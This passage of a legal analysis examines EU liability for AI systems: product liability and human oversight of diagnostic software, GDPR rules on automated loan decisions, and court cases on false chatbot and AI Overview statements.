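Wei and colleagues add that liability rules can encourage doctors to agree with a system that gives no reasons. In their model, a doctor who disagrees with a correct system bears the full loss, *L*, while one who agrees with a wrong system bears only a share, *S*, because the manufacturer may bear the rest. If the system is right with probability *p*, agreeing costs the doctor (1 − *p*)*S* on average and disagreeing costs *pL*, so agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *L*). With a full loss of €100,000 and a share of €25,000, agreeing is cheaper if the system is right more than 20% of the time.

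The model leaves out the doctor's own reading of the scan, so it probably exaggerates how readily a confident radiologist would defer to the software. A claimant could still use it to argue that rubber-stamping is foreseeable. Wei and colleagues also cite radiology research in which doctors judged most independently when the software acted as a second reader, after they had formed their own view. A provider can build that order into its product, which is likely to achieve more than a notice.

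### When the court presumes a defect

The patient normally has to prove the defect, but Article 10 contains several rebuttable presumptions, meaning facts the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves them. The court presumes a defect if the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence, if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage, or if the patient shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered.

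If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with it, the court also presumes the causal link. Claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case despite the disclosure of evidence, particularly because of technical complexity, need to show only that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The preamble mentions machine learning as one source of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the software works.

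Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and breaching it could trigger the presumption about safety requirements. Ebers and colleagues think it does, because Article 14 protects health among other things, and a partial overlap with the directive's aims should be enough. A purely formal breach, such as a missing CE mark, would not count. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a law firm analysis, also treats breaches of the Act's safety duties as able to trigger the presumption.

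Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) is less sure. It classes human oversight as a "process-oriented" duty, alongside risk management and documentation, and argues that breaching such a duty does not necessarily make a product unsafe, but leaves the answer to the courts. Article 14 does not fit that category well, because it requires the system itself to be designed so that people can oversee it, including through suitable interface tools. The lack of a stop button, for example, is a feature of the product. The objection applies better to risk management, although *Product Risks Today* later gives a failure of risk management as an example of a breach that can raise the presumption.

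Ebers and colleagues consider that rules on how to use AI are irrelevant to whether the product is defective. If the hospital breaches Article 26 by assigning an untrained radiologist, the breach does not raise a presumption against the provider.

Article 14 does not apply yet, so nobody can breach it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date Article 14 will start to apply to AI in regulated products. These include most diagnostic software, which EU law regulates as a medical device.

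The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from a device's ergonomics as far as possible. They must address risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. If a confusing screen breaches these requirements and the new directive covers the software, the patient can invoke the presumption of defectiveness.

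In a physical injury case, a court applying Article 7 can already ask whether, for example, a radiologist had a realistic chance of checking the result. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper that models oversight mathematically, therefore goes too far for these cases in concluding that until late 2027 only contracts, if anything, will settle whether a human fallback is real.

### Is a system that people cannot oversee defective?

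A claimant could argue that the lack of effective oversight is itself the defect, even if the algorithm is as accurate as the provider promised. This can be easier to prove, because a judge can see that a screen hides the scan, while showing that a neural network performed worse than it should takes data and expert witnesses.

Once Article 14 applies, the claimant will have a strong argument that the system is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU law requires, and Ebers and colleagues regard the AI Act's safety requirements as a minimum. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not merely that one be present. If the screen is unworkable, the provider could not remedy the defect by telling the hospital to have a radiologist sit in front of it.

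Until then, the claimant has to rely on what the public is entitled to expect, and people do not expect to supervise every product. Drivers, for example, do not expect to override an airbag during a crash. If scan software were more accurate alone than with a radiologist correcting it, a court might reasonably decide that the lack of an override did not make it less safe.

The argument is much stronger where the provider relies on the human check. Many providers sell diagnostic software as an assistant and tell hospitals that a doctor must confirm every result. The provider's case that the product is safe then depends partly on the doctor, so it fails if the software gives the doctor no workable way to disagree.

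She would also need a causal link. If the radiologist never opened the file, a better screen would have changed nothing, and the provider could rebut any presumption that the bad screen caused the harm. A negligence claim against the hospital would then be more promising.

Good oversight design does not guarantee that a product will be found non-defective. Ebers and colleagues explain that compliance with safety law is evidence that a product is not defective, but people may be entitled to expect more than the legal minimum. A manufacturer has a defence if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. They doubt that providers will often succeed with this defence under the AI Act, because its requirements are too general to force anyone to adopt a dangerous design.

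### What the logs can prove

Under Article 9, if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must, at her request, order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The provider may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in a form people can understand. The provider can also request evidence from the patient, such as her medical records.

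In a product liability claim over a missed tumour, oversight logs can decide the case for either side. If they show that the software marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the software worked correctly and the patient has no product claim over the miss. If they show that radiologists in twenty hospitals kept correcting the software on the same kind of tumour, the patient has evidence of a pattern of errors rather than a single miss.

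Such a pattern of doctors' corrections also weakens two of the provider's defences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence. It can also argue that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect lies in software, or in a missing safety update, that is still within its control. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, gives this continued control as a reason why the moment of sale is no longer so decisive under the directive. A provider that collects doctors' corrections should therefore use them to fix the software.

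Having no logs also creates a liability risk, because the court presumes a defect if the law requires a product to record its operation and the product cannot do so. Ebers and colleagues apply this to the AI Act's logging requirement in Article 12, which will start to apply on the same dates as Article 14.

However, the hospital holds many of the useful records and is not a defendant. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The hospital might also have deleted the logs, since the AI Act usually requires it to keep them for only six months. The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. A provider that hopes to rely on the hospital's logs should agree on a longer retention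 period in the contract, within the limits of data protection law.

### When the doctor or the patient is also at fault

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability where a defect also caused the damage. Suppose the late diagnosis costs the patient €200,000, the software was defective, and a court would put 60% of the blame on the radiologist. The patient can still recover the full amount from the provider. National law determines whether the provider can then recover part of it from the hospital.

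This is the main reason a human reviewer protects a provider less than the usual advice implies. A reviewer who catches the error prevents the claim, but if the reviewer misses it, the provider owes the patient as much as it would have without a reviewer.

The patient's own fault, by contrast, can lead a court to reduce or refuse her compensation. The preamble's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A patient who ignores repeated letters asking her to come back for another scan might also lose part of her claim. The rule also covers fault by people for whom the injured person is responsible, which does not include a patient's radiologist.

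Disclosure to users can therefore reduce the damages a provider owes, even though it cannot cure a defect. If a user of a symptom-checking app ignores a clear instruction to call an ambulance about chest pain and goes to bed instead, his own fault may count against him. It would be much harder to blame him for trusting a wrong answer if the only warning was a line in the app's footer that AI can make mistakes.

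The provider cannot use its terms of use to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Article 15 prohibits such exclusions and limits in both contracts and national law, and the preamble specifically rules out financial caps. Disclaimers may have more effect on claims outside product liability.

### The missed tumour under two designs

Suppose two providers sell the same algorithm with different user interfaces. In the better design, the radiologist reads the scan first, and the software then shows its marks, their estimated certainty and any problem with image quality. It records both readings. In the poorer design, the software first displays "no findings" above a confirm button. Opening the scan takes three clicks, and the log records only that the radiologist clicked confirm.

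| Question | Better design | Poorer design |
|---|---|---|
| Will someone notice the tumour? | More likely | Less likely |
| How can the patient prove a defect? | Mainly by showing that the algorithm was not safe enough | By attacking the algorithm, the screen or both |
| Could a breach of oversight rules raise a presumption of defect? | Unlikely | Yes, under medical device rules now and Article 14 later |
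| What can the log show? | What the software and the radiologist each found | That someone clicked "confirm" |
| Does the radiologist's mistake reduce what a liable provider owes the patient? | No | No |
| Can the provider recover money from the hospital? | It has a better case | It has a worse case, because its design invited the mistake |

If the algorithm was as safe as people are entitled to expect, the provider with the better design should win, and the patient would have to sue the hospital or the radiologist for negligence. The other provider could lose even though it used the same algorithm, because its screen made the error hard to notice. If the algorithm itself was defective and caused the harm, both providers are liable in full.

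The provider and the doctor can also both be liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a patient goes home for six months after a false negative. The manufacturer is liable if the device was defective, and the doctor is liable in negligence for relying on the result without the required oversight.

In practice, patients have often not sued the manufacturer. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study that counted only 547 product liability cases across 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, little more than one per country per year. They point to the cost of litigation, which rises with technical complexity, and expect patients to sue the doctor or hospital when responsibility is unclear. The new presumptions should make suing the manufacturer more attractive, but no court has yet applied them. A health insurer that has paid for the treatment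 can also bring the claim in the patient's place if national law transfers her rights to it, and it can better afford the experts.

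## When a human reviewer takes a decision out of the data protection rules on automated decisions

A human reviewer can change which data protection rules apply to a decision, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour does not change the rules on the provider's product liability. If a loan officer really decides whether to lend, the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If the officer merely confirms what the software recommended, Article 22 applies, and a lender that assumed otherwise has probably breached it.

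### What Article 22 forbids and what it allows

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It expressly includes decisions based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, as in credit scoring. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. A chatbot's general answer about fees would not be one.

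In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* explains. The prohibition applies whether or not the applicant objects, even though the article uses the word "right".

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may let software decide if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
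- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

Both of these exceptions are hard for a lender to use. The EU's data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly in guidelines they revised in 2018, so a lender that employs loan officers will find it hard to explain why only software could decide. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the lender offers no other way to apply.

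A lender can therefore comply by having a person decide each application, or by relying on an exception and having a person reconsider the software's decision when an applicant asks. Article 22 still applies in the second case despite the human review, because the software has already made the decision. A lender whose officer only rubber-stamps refusals may be worse off than under either arrangement. Article 22 applies to those refusals too, but the lender has probably not secured an exception or told applicants how to contest the result, because it thought the article did not apply.

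A decision outside Article 22 must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. The lender needs a legal basis for using the data, and Article 5 requires it to keep personal data accurate. If the software reads a monthly income of €4,200 as €420, the lender may have breached that duty even if a conscientious officer reviewed the file.

### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay and sells them to banks. In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told this person their score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting of the data secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

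The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It relied on the German court's statement that a poor score led to a refusal by the bank "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this is a finding of fact, so another scoring company could win on different evidence.

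The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made the decision, the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank usually could not explain a score it had not calculated. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

The involvement of bank employees did not take SCHUFA's scoring outside the rules on automated decisions. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that human involvement does not matter if people almost always follow the score. That is a fair reading, though the court did not examine how any particular bank employee worked.

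The share of recommended refusals that the loan officer overturns is a better figure to examine than the overall agreement rate, because the CJEU relied on what happened after a poor score. Suppose the lender's software handles 1,000 applications a month and recommends refusing 200 of them, and the officer changes 20 of those refusals to approvals. The officer agrees with 98% of all recommendations, which looks like rubber-stamping, but overturns 10% of the refusals. If the officer had overturned only one of the 200 refusals, the lender would be very close to the facts in the SCHUFA case.

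The court did not set a percentage, and a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that an officer is just following the software. An officer who studies 200 files and agrees with 199 recommendations may do so because the software is good. The lender would then need other evidence that the officer formed a view of each case.

The lender could argue that the SCHUFA ruling does not apply to it, because it runs the software itself and can explain the result. On this argument, there is no second company and so no gap in protection. I doubt this would succeed, because the court also wanted to stop companies from circumventing Article 22, and a lender could circumvent it by dividing one decision between its software and an employee.

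If a provider only supplies the software, the lender makes the decision. But a provider that calculates scores from its own database and sells them to many lenders is in much the same position as SCHUFA. It could be making automated decisions itself if its customers rely strongly enough on the scores. It can influence that reliance by contract but cannot easily check it.

### What makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful

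The authorities' 2018 guidelines warn that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on more detailed guidance, which also covers time pressure and the design of the system. In the loan case, the evidence might look like this:

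| Factor | Suggests that the officer decided | Suggests that the software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The officer can approve a loan against the recommendation | Only a manager can reverse a refusal, but anyone can confirm one |
| Competence | The officer knows lending and the software's common errors | The officer cannot explain what the score measures |
| Information | The screen shows the payslip and the main reasons for the score | The screen shows only the score |
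| Time | The workload allows the officer to read each file | Hourly targets leave time only to click |
| Actual overrides | The officer sometimes disagrees and records why | Nobody has disagreed for months, even on files with obvious errors |

Whether human review takes a decision out of the rules depends on more than one factor. The officer needs the payslip to find the missing digit and the authority to act on the error.

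A court may look closely at how far humans were involved in a decision. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that members of a specialist team had reviewed the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

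In the Ola case, the court applied the rules on automated decisions to fraud probability scores and to earnings profiles that the company used in allocating work. A score that affects someone's income enough can therefore bring a company under Article 22, even if the company hasn't dismissed anyone or refused anything outright.

These rulings do not bind courts outside the Netherlands, and they came eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, but they are still the best illustration of what a company may have to prove. Showing a review team on an organisation chart was not enough. The lender would need records of who looked at the applicant's file, what that person could see and why they agreed with the software. It should also consider contacting applicants when something looks odd, since one phone call about an income of €420 would have exposed the mistake.

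The review must also happen before the decision takes effect. Suppose the lender automatically refuses everyone who scores below 400 and sends only applicants between 400 and 600 to a loan officer. The refusals below 400 are solely automated because nobody reviewed them first. A monthly check of a sample may help the lender find faults, but does not change this.

Complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not guarantee that a decision falls outside the data protection rules on automated decisions, because neither article requires a person to decide each application.

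### What the lender must be able to explain

If Article 22 applies, the lender must tell applicants that it uses automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Under Article 15(1)(h), an applicant can also ask for this information after the decision.

In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet why. The CJEU held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result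 might be enough.

To answer the refused applicant adequately, the lender might explain that the software used a monthly income of €420, classed this as too low for the repayments, and would have recommended approval at €2,700 or more. She would see the error at once. The duty to explain is one of the few legal duties in this area that could also prevent harm, provided the answer arrives while the flat is still for sale. The GDPR gives the lender a month to reply, and up to three months for complex requests, so a lender that wants to prevent the loss should put the explanation in the refusal letter.

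The lender cannot simply refuse to explain the decision because the software is a trade secret. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the applicant's interests against the company's. The lender also cannot tell the applicant that the provider won't share the information, so it needs a contract that obliges the provider to supply enough for an explanation.

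Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, whether or not the decision was solely automated. It covers people significantly affected by a deployer's decision based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. A real human decision can therefore take the lender outside Article 15(1)(h), but not outside Article 86. The lender would have to explain what the software recommended and what the officer did with the recommendation, and would have to admit it if the officer did nothing.

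It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. Lawmakers postponed the chapter of high-risk rules, but Article 86 is outside that chapter, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026. The lender could reply that a right tied to high-risk systems makes little sense until the postponed rules apply. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

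Consumer credit law goes further for ordinary personal loans. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer made the final decision. The directive does not cover loans for buying a home, so the applicant who lost her flat cannot use it.

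Failing to explain a decision can be expensive even if the decision was right, because the person affected doesn't have to show that the software made a mistake. In the Austrian dispute, according to the CJEU, a court had already found in a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalty payments for not giving drivers the information required by the April ruling. An authority can also fine a company for such a failure.

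### Damages under Article 82

A person can claim compensation under Article 82 from the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the lender. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, is liable only if it breaches its own duties or ignores the controller's lawful instructions. A provider that only sold the software and never handled the applicant's data is neither a controller nor a processor.

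For a German applicant, a claim under Article 82 avoids the main obstacle to an ordinary tort claim, because it covers purely financial loss. Besides the breach, she must prove that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it, according to the law firm William Fry. If a proper review would have caught the missing digit, she can link the loss of the flat to the lack of such a review. If her debts would have led to a refusal anyway, the breach caused her no financial loss, though she might still claim for distress.

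Non-material damage, such as distress, does not have to be serious to be compensated, but the sums can be small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people who had lost control of their Facebook data and suffered no further harm. In February 2025 it again accepted loss of control as damage, in a case where state employees had handled the personnel files of federal civil servants without authority (Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). Loss of control is a weaker basis for a claim over a refused loan, because the applicant gave the lender her payslip herself. She has a better claim for the money she lost and any distress she can prove.

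The lender escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In *GP v juris GmbH* (April 2024), the CJEU held that a company cannot avoid liability simply by blaming someone who acts under its authority, because it must make sure that its employees follow instructions, a point that Claeys & Engels' *Can an employer be exempt from liability for breaches of the GDPR* emphasises. In that case, a self-employed lawyer kept receiving advertising from juris, a legal database company, after he had objected to it, and the company suggested that an employee had not followed its instructions. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), a company can at most argue that the employee was acting on their own account and outside their duties.

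Instructing officers to open every payslip therefore does not by itself protect the lender if a hurried officer confirms the refusal without opening them. Arguably, this lapse also made the refusal solely automated, although the 2018 guidelines mainly address routine rubber-stamping. Spot checks would give the lender better evidence than a policy document, and might catch the lapse before the applicant loses her flat. But even good spot checks may not free the lender from liability if the officer was merely careless in doing the job. Careful supervision can, however, defeat a German tort claim under § 831.

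Oversight will not reduce the award either. Compensation under Article 82 covers the person's damage and does not punish the company, so the court does not use the GDPR's criteria for fines. The award does not depend on how many rules the company broke in the same processing operation or how hard it tried to comply.

### The pending changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, separately from the AI Act changes that took effect in July 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 now prohibits automated decisions with some exceptions, whereas the proposal would permit them under certain conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

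The member states have resisted the first change more than the second. In April, the presidency of their Council described a compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). A June draft also kept the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). However, its preamble stated that a company is not prevented from relying on the contract exception just because a human could make the decision. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

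The same draft would make it easier to refuse abusive requests for information, such as those meant to provoke a refusal so that the person can demand compensation. An applicant who wants to know why she was turned down for a loan is not doing that, so this change is unlikely to relieve the lender of explaining its decision.

The Council of the EU agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has settled its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. But the privacy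 group noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, so the final wording is hard to predict. As of early December 2026, the existing Article 22 still applies.

If the easier contract test becomes law, the lender could more readily let software refuse loans and offer human review only to applicants who ask for it. It would have less need to involve an officer in every decision to comply with the GDPR, but it would still have to explain refusals and provide a reviewer with real authority to reverse them.

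## What telling users about AI does to liability

No loan officer reads the chatbot's answers before customers do, so the lender cannot point to human review when one of them is wrong. It has to rely on what it told customers about the chatbot. Many companies put this into a single line under the chat window, which can contain three quite different messages:

- an AI notice, such as "You are talking to an AI system";
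- an error warning, such as "Answers may be wrong, so check your contract";
- a disclaimer, such as "We accept no liability for these answers".

Telling users that they are dealing with AI fulfils a legal duty, so it protects mainly against fines. A warning about possible errors can prevent harm and sometimes reduces the damages owed. A disclaimer of liability does not prevent harm, and courts often refuse to enforce it.

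### What the AI Act requires companies to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider whose AI system interacts directly with people must design it so that they are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The notice must be clear and given no later than the first contact with the system, so a sentence in the terms of use is not enough. For the lender's chatbot, this duty falls on the software company, unless the lender is itself the provider.

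Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, although lawmakers gave systems already on the market by August a few extra months. A company must disclose that a deepfake it publishes is artificial. It must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A company that accepts this responsibility will struggle to argue later that the text was not its own.

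Article 26(11) requires the lender to tell applicants about the screening system, a duty postponed to December 2027. According to the Act's preamble, applicants should also be told what the system is for, what kind of decision it makes and that they have a right to an explanation. The notice may prompt the refused applicant to ask for an explanation, which could prevent her loss or, if it comes too late, give her the basis for a claim. The notice can therefore reduce harm and still lead to more lawsuits.

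Neither article requires an error warning or determines who pays for a wrong answer. According to the AI Act's preamble, complying with the transparency duties does not make the system's use or its output lawful under other rules. Consumer associations can ask a court to stop a company from omitting the AI notice, because the EU's Representative Actions Directive covers the AI Act.

### The chatbot that invented specialist titles

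On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic, whether its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. In further answers it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training, and the clinic's web pages had never said otherwise.

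The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, demanded €260 in costs and a signed promise to stop, with a penalty for any repetition. The clinic switched the chatbot off at once. It then had the chatbot instructed to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a filter that blocked the word. But it refused to sign or pay, so the association sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm under the law against unfair competition.

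The clinic argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and no human controlled what it told people. An outside firm had built it and trained it only on the clinic's accurate web pages. In any case, the clinic said, the public knows that AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles.

On 12 May 2026 the court rejected all of this. It treated the chatbot as a technical means that the clinic used to communicate with patients and sufficiently controlled. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 2021 of software that generates contracts from a customer's answers. In both cases a company decides to use the software, though no human decides on each output. The clinic's quick repair weakened its defence because it proved that the clinic could control what the chatbot told people about specialists. The clinic could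 not shift the blame to its contractor either, since competition law makes a company responsible for the acts of those it engages.

The court knew of no general rule that consumers assume a chatbot's answers need checking. It held that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. If customers distrusted such answers, the clinic would hardly have put a chatbot on its website. On this reasoning, an AI notice alone does not make users cautious and may even increase their trust.

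The court cited no survey for this view of the public, and another court could see it differently as people gain experience with chatbots. The clinic relied on what people generally know about AI rather than on a specific warning next to the answers, so a company that displayed such a warning could try to distinguish its case. Accurate information elsewhere on the website did not help the clinic.

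The judges added that the clinic would have lost even if the law had only required reasonable precautions. The clinic should have dealt with the problem before launch, because patients were bound to ask about specialist qualifications, healthcare standards are strict, and the filter was easy to install. The court left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

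The law firm Härting points out that companies can hardly foresee every answer a chatbot might give, and so may learn of a violation only when it happens. That is a fair objection for unusual questions, but a lender whose chatbot discusses loans should expect customers to ask obvious ones, such as what early repayment costs.

The court prohibited the three statements, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered the clinic to pay the €260. Repairing the chatbot did not remove the legal risk of repetition, because removing it usually requires a signed promise with a penalty attached. The judgment was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new questions about who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements.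 DLA Piper (2026) reads the ruling, together with a second case, as an early sign that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other website content.

### Google's label and source links

Sixteen days later, Munich Regional Court I ruled on AI Overviews, the generated summaries that can appear above Google's search results. Google does label each summary as AI in its heading, and it provides links to the summary's sources and a menu with more information about those sources.

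In January 2026, a search for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI overview that began with "yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) explains that the AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source listed, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

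The court held that the overview was Google's own content, for which Google was directly responsible. The overview organised, evaluated and reworded material from the linked pages, included advice, and made claims that none of those pages contained. The court rejected Google's argument that it merely displayed other people's information and that users could see this from the links.

Google therefore also lost the protection that intermediaries have. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that only stores content for its users is generally not liable for that content until it learns that the content is illegal, and German courts protect ordinary search results in a similar way. Neither rule covered the overview. Feng reaches the same conclusion about the Digital Services Act in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, arguing that an AI system's output is not information that a user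 has provided and asked the company to store.

The court gave the label and the links little weight. It accepted that users might be able to check an overview against its sources, and might even know that they should. But a speaker is normally still liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. German courts apply the same rule to newspaper headlines that people understand without reading the article. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court also doubted that the feature would be very useful if people had to open every link to verify it.

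The remark about the missing hint lets companies argue that a prominent warning inside the answer would have changed the result. That argument would probably fail when the answer makes accusations against other people. The court classed some of the statements about the publisher, including the one about subscription traps, as opinions rather than claims of fact, but prohibited them anyway because no true facts supported them. It also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, since an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction.

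A better complaints procedure might have helped Google more than a better label. The court considered whether a company should have to check an AI statement only after someone reports it, but did not need to decide this because the publisher had complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publisher to an online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. Feng would make liability depend on this kind of notice in most cases, but would require companies to monitor proactively where the risk is higher.

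The AI Act did not help the publisher. According to LG München I, the Act at most allows a complaint to the supervisory authority, in addition to any claims under other law.

Google said it planned to appeal, Xpert.Digital reported. The ruling came in interim proceedings, which cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice. That court could settle the question only in a full lawsuit.

### The opposite result in Berlin, and two earlier cases

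Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court accepted much of the argument that Google had lost there. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its fragrances. The court held that an ordinarily attentive user recognises such answers as a new format for search results, especially because they contain many links. It also held that Google did not have to distance itself from the content and had not itself used the company's trade marks.

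*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), an analysis by the law firm SKW Schwarz, treats the two rulings as compatible. The Berlin answers largely matched the ordinary search results, whereas the Munich overview added claims of its own. The question in trade mark law is also narrower, namely whether Google used the brands in its own commercial communication.

The courts do disagree about Google's control over its AI answers. The Berlin judges held that Google does not steer their content, while the Munich judges held that only Google can influence the algorithms behind them. If higher courts follow Berlin on this, companies that clearly present AI answers as summaries of other people's pages may gain some protection. The lender would gain little, because a customer who asks the lender's chatbot about the lender's fees expects the lender's answer, not a search result.

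In 2024, Kiel Regional Court ruled on a simpler system. A business information portal wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets, because its software had assigned an official notice to the wrong company. The court held the portal's operator directly responsible, since it had chosen to publish information automatically. Feng noted in 2025 that this judgment was not yet final.

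In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction prohibiting xAI from repeating a false claim by its chatbot Grok that the campaign group Campact received government money. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the group discovered the claim because the exchange was publicly visible on X. The court granted the injunction even though Grok is openly an AI system.

### From injunctions to damages

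The claimants in all these German cases sought to stop statements rather than win compensation for them, so the cases are a limited guide to what a company might owe for a wrong answer. A court can prohibit a false statement even if the company was not careless, but damages generally require fault. Disclosure can help a company more in a damages case, because the court also considers what the customer knew and did.

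In Canada's best-known chatbot case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a flight at the normal price after a death in the family and claim the bereavement discount later. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. Kanzlei Dr. Bahr's *Zivilgericht British-Columbia* reproduces the main passages of the decision.

Air Canada had suggested that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but the airline had not told Moffatt that one page was more reliable than another, so he was entitled to rely on the chatbot. The tribunal also accepted that he would not have flown at such short notice if he had known he would have to pay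 the full fare.

The decision does not bind courts in the EU. The law firm expects a similar result under German law, though it considers many details unsettled.

In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU held that UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had engaged in a misleading commercial practice under EU consumer law by giving a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, which caused him extra costs of less than €20. The court reached this conclusion even though UPC had made an honest mistake, only one customer was affected, and he could have found the right date himself. If a lender's chatbot misstates a fee, a court is therefore unlikely to accept the defence that the contract contained the correct figure.

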